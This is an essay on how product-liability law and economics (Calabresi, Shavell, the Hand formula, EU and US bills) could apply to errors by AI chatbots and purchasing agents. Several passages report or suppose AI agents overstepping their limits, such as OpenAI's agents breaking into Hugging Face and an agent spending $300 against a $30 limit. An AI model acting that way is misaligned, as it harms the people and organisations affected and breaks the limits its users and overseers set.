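Holding AI to the same standard as other goods could mean that it must fail as rarely as a kettle, and a chatbot would probably have to decline most questions to do that. It could also mean that AI companies are liable for failures under the same law as kettle makers. The economic case for this is strong when AI injures people. But the same law would do little about everyday errors that only cost money, because kettle makers rarely pay damages for those either.

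### Why economists want makers to pay

A company that doesn't pay for the harm its product does has too little reason to prevent it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, often by placing the loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a chatbot, that is often the company, which can correct a wrong voting deadline for everyone at once, whereas a voter who checks the deadline protects only herself. The user can avoid the harm more easily when it depends on something only she knows, such as an allergy she didn't mention.

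Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two main ways of making companies pay for accidents. Both can give a company reason to take proper care, but under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability it pays for those too, and the price of its product has to cover that cost.

Suppose a careful company can provide a chatbot for $20 a year, and its answers still cause an average of $3 of injuries per user. Under negligence, the company isn't liable for those injuries, so it charges $20. Someone who values the chatbot at $21 and doesn't know about the injuries will buy it, although she would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the injuries, so it charges $23 and she doesn't buy it. If she had known about the $3, she would have refused it under either rule. Strict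 liability therefore matters most when customers underestimate a risk, and chatbot users rarely know the failure rate.

### A small error that reaches millions

Judges have a formula for how much care is enough to avoid a finding of negligence. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to report the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

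*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. He held that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the cost of each extra precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Courts make much the same comparison when they apply the risk-utility test to product designs.

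The formula can require a company to prevent even trivial errors if they reach enough people. Suppose people ask a chatbot 20 million times a year how long they have to return something to a shop. It gives the wrong deadline 6% of the time, and a quarter of the wrong answers each cost someone $20. The losses come to $6 million a year, or 30 cents per question. Connecting the chatbot to shops' current policies would cost $1.5 million a year and prevent two-thirds of the losses, saving users $4 million, so the company should do it under Hand's formula.

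A start-up whose chatbot got one million such questions would pay the same $1.5 million to save its users $200,000, so the formula would not require the precaution. The precaution would save users as much as it cost the company at 7.5 million questions a year. A large company can therefore be careless to accept a failure rate that would be reasonable for a small one.

In practice, the law would probably not make either company pay. The losses are purely economic, and few people would sue over $20 even if they could. If one victim in 100 claimed, the large company would save only $40,000 in compensation by spending $1.5 million. A court could in theory multiply the damages by 100 to make up for the victims who don't claim. Class actions, or state lawsuits like those against OpenAI, are a more realistic way to combine many small losses.

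### The case for a lighter standard

One argument for leniency is that AI companies receive only part of the benefit their products bring. Suppose a chatbot's medical answers are worth $10 million a year to its users beyond what they pay, and do $3 million of harm, while the company makes a profit of $2 million. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 million a year and might stop answering medical questions. Its users would then lose a net benefit of $7 million a year.

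*Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive made a broader argument of this kind, but excluded "catastrophic risks" from what people should accept. People can accept that a useful product will do some harm without agreeing that its victims should bear the losses.

The company in the example could also raise its prices, since it needs only $1 million of the $10 million its users gain. Makers of ordinary goods such as kettles don't capture the full value of their products either. The argument is stronger when a product benefits people who never buy it, as a vaccine does by slowing the spread of a disease. Since the late 1980s, American law has limited lawsuits against the makers of many vaccines, but a fund financed by a tax on each dose compensates people injured by those vaccines. A similar fund for AI could protect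 useful products while still compensating the people they harm.

Another argument is that users can check the results. In the example about shops' return policies, suppose looking up the right date takes two minutes, worth 50 cents. If users did this for all 20 million questions, they would spend $10 million worth of time to avoid $6 million of losses, most of which the company could prevent for $1.5 million. Where checking is easy, courts can reduce compensation for users who didn't check, as they often do for careless users of other products. The argument doesn't apply to people defamed by a chatbot.

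A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that liability for widely sold products may cost more than it is worth, because bad publicity drives customers away from dangerous products, regulators set safety standards, and many victims have insurance. Lawsuits also consume roughly a dollar in legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too weak to justify giving up liability, which also lets injured people hold a manufacturer to account.

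Popular chatbots are as widely sold as almost any product, but market pressure and regulation, the forces Polinsky and Shavell relied on, are weak against chatbots' ordinary errors. Customers can't punish a company for mistakes they don't notice, and they can't easily cancel a bundled feature. Regulators have mostly not set maximum error rates. Their point about the cost of lawsuits does apply, because suing over a single $20 mistake would cost far more than $20. A refund guarantee like the one American Express announced for purchases made by AI agents would compensate people much more cheaply.

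### Standards in between

Courts could ask whether an AI product did as well as a competent human. Ryan Abbott proposed a version of this test in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argued that once a machine is safer than a person at a task, courts should judge its maker by negligence instead of strict liability, so that the law doesn't discourage companies from replacing more dangerous human workers.

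If AI products are held to the standard of a human doing the same task, it is hard to decide which human a chatbot should be compared with. A pharmacist might be the right comparison for a question about a medicine's dose, but without the chatbot the user may have just guessed. The standard also doesn't account for the risk that a model makes the same mistake for thousands of people. AI purchasing agents are easier to judge. A human assistant who has permission to spend $30 on a shirt and spends $300 would normally owe the customer the difference, so the provider of an AI agent that did the same would owe it too.

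Lawmakers could instead make the standard stricter as the stakes rise. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes applying the American rule for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, under which people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. That rule traditionally covers injuries and damaged property, so it would not help someone whose AI agent wasted her money.

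The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability only to the most powerful models and only after a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Ordinary agent errors would fall far below these thresholds. For example, 10,000 wrong purchases a week at $30 each would cause losses of about $16 million a year, none of it property damage.

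A standard for everyday products would need much lower thresholds. A chatbot's maker might owe nothing for a wrong museum date but have to pay for any injury caused by a wrong dose. An agent's provider might owe nothing if the agent mistakenly buys a printer cartridge that the customer can return, but have to refund a non-refundable flight. The standard would be simpler to apply to agents because the price of each purchase is on record, whereas a chatbot's maker often can't tell why someone is asking a question.

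Finally, the law could protect companies from liability if they test their products and publish the error rates. For example, a company might report that 2% of its chatbot's answers about doses are wrong, let outside testers confirm the figure, and pay compensation only if the true rate proved higher. Users would then know how much checking was worthwhile. But people harmed by the 2% of wrong answers would get nothing. A company that accurately published a rate of 30% would also have the same protection, so the law would need to set a maximum rate.

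The table shows how these standards would probably treat three errors.

| Standard | Chatbot gives a wrong tax deadline | Chatbot gives a dangerous dose | Agent spends $300 against a $30 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same law as for a kettle | Depends on the contract | Company pays if the product is defective | Depends on the contract |
| Competent human | Company pays if a competent tax adviser would have got it right | Company pays if a competent pharmacist would have got it right | Company pays the extra $270 |
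| Stricter with higher stakes | Company pays little or nothing | Company pays however careful it was | Depends on the threshold |
| Protection for testing and publishing | Company pays only if its error rate is above the published one | Company pays only if its error rate is above the published one | Company pays only if its error rate is above the published one |

### Europe's argument about phone chargers

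The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would still have required people to prove fault but made their claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, in a debate about global rules for AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

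Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the law to treat AI companies like other manufacturers. "If a phone charger explodes in your house ..." she said. She said people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" by demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind. She said the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, told an interviewer that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

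Members did not divide strictly along party lines. The German conservative Axel Voss called for liability requirements, international inspections, and compulsory testing of AI systems before they go on sale. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had repeatedly said earlier that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

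Van Sparrentak's comparison applies best to safety failures, and the EU has already done much of what it implies. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules will treat software that injures someone much like a charger that does. The withdrawn directive would have been more lenient to AI companies because it required fault. But the new rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under them after a break-in by AI agents. They also don't cover a model that its developer is still testing and has never supplied to anyone. Van Sparrentak wants a new law that covers testing and development, which would help fill that gap.

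The comparison fits everyday wrong answers less well, because they are more like a charger that works slowly. People don't expect a manufacturer to pay damages for an evening lost to slow charging.

### The American bills

US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child, and asked why AI should be any different. The Tech Justice Law Project, which has represented families suing chatbot makers, endorsed the bill.

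*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary by Durbin and Hawley, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Individuals, groups in class actions and state attorneys general could bring these claims in federal court. Companies could not use their terms of service to limit liability unreasonably. A business that uses someone else's model would usually be liable only if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the product, but it could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm occurred earlier.

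The bill would largely settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, though companies could still argue that its answers are protected speech. Another Senate proposal would be more useful to someone whose AI agent overspends because, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it would cover financial harm as well as injuries and property damage. That goes beyond the law for ordinary goods such as kettles, which is reasonable for a product that handles money.

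The break-in at Hugging Face gave Congress a new reason to act. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That describes strict liability, but the bill he had announced the day before was milder. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, and someone injured by a defective kettle has to prove neither. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill covering both civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

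Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators at the hearing to adopt strict liability, though he thought existing state tort law could partly serve the same purpose. Other Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). If he is right, supporters of strict liability will need Congress or the states to pass it.

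Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI. A company that sells a model can raise the price to cover expected claims, but a developer who gives one away can't. Kahn adds that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that has to pay for misuse wants more control over how people use its model.

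The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating a different bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block unsafe releases. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Their draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode the state tort law behind most of the lawsuits against chatbot makers, ordinary users could have less protection than they do now.

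Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That would help bystanders, who have no contract with the developer.

### Bills that would protect developers

OpenAI has supported both more liability and less. Munis (2026) reports that in April 2026 it was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. Under SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for a disaster if it had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill's thresholds include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

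Those thresholds are close to the ones in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, but that bill would make a developer pay for a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness, while SB 3444 would protect the developer. A kettle maker can't get such protection by publishing safety reports.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, citing Politico, likens it to what the European Socialists and Greens want. Altman's idea appears to be much narrower, however. The Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models in general, while his framework would not help someone whose chatbot got a tax deadline wrong.

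The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, concerns more ordinary errors. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish the models' specifications. According to PYMNTS, Lummis said the professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This follows Calabresi's reasoning if the professional can check the work with little effort. A doctor can check a short summary of a consultation more easily than a lawyer can check a long brief.

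### When paying afterwards is not enough

Even strict liability may not prevent the worst failures, because a company can't pay more than it has, as Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company worth $1 billion that risks causing $50 billion of damage has little reason to worry about the last $49 billion. Bankruptcy can also leave smaller claims unpaid. Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, and Kahn notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

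Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on liability alone could be counterproductive for the most advanced AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that finds a danger in its own tests creates evidence that a claimant can use against it, so it may prefer not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

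In the United States, the draft Great American AI Act would require large AI developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

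Everyday errors need fewer of these measures. If an AI product buys a $300 shirt by mistake, a large AI company can afford to refund it. The customer will also usually notice the mistake and can complain, which is less likely with a wrong answer.
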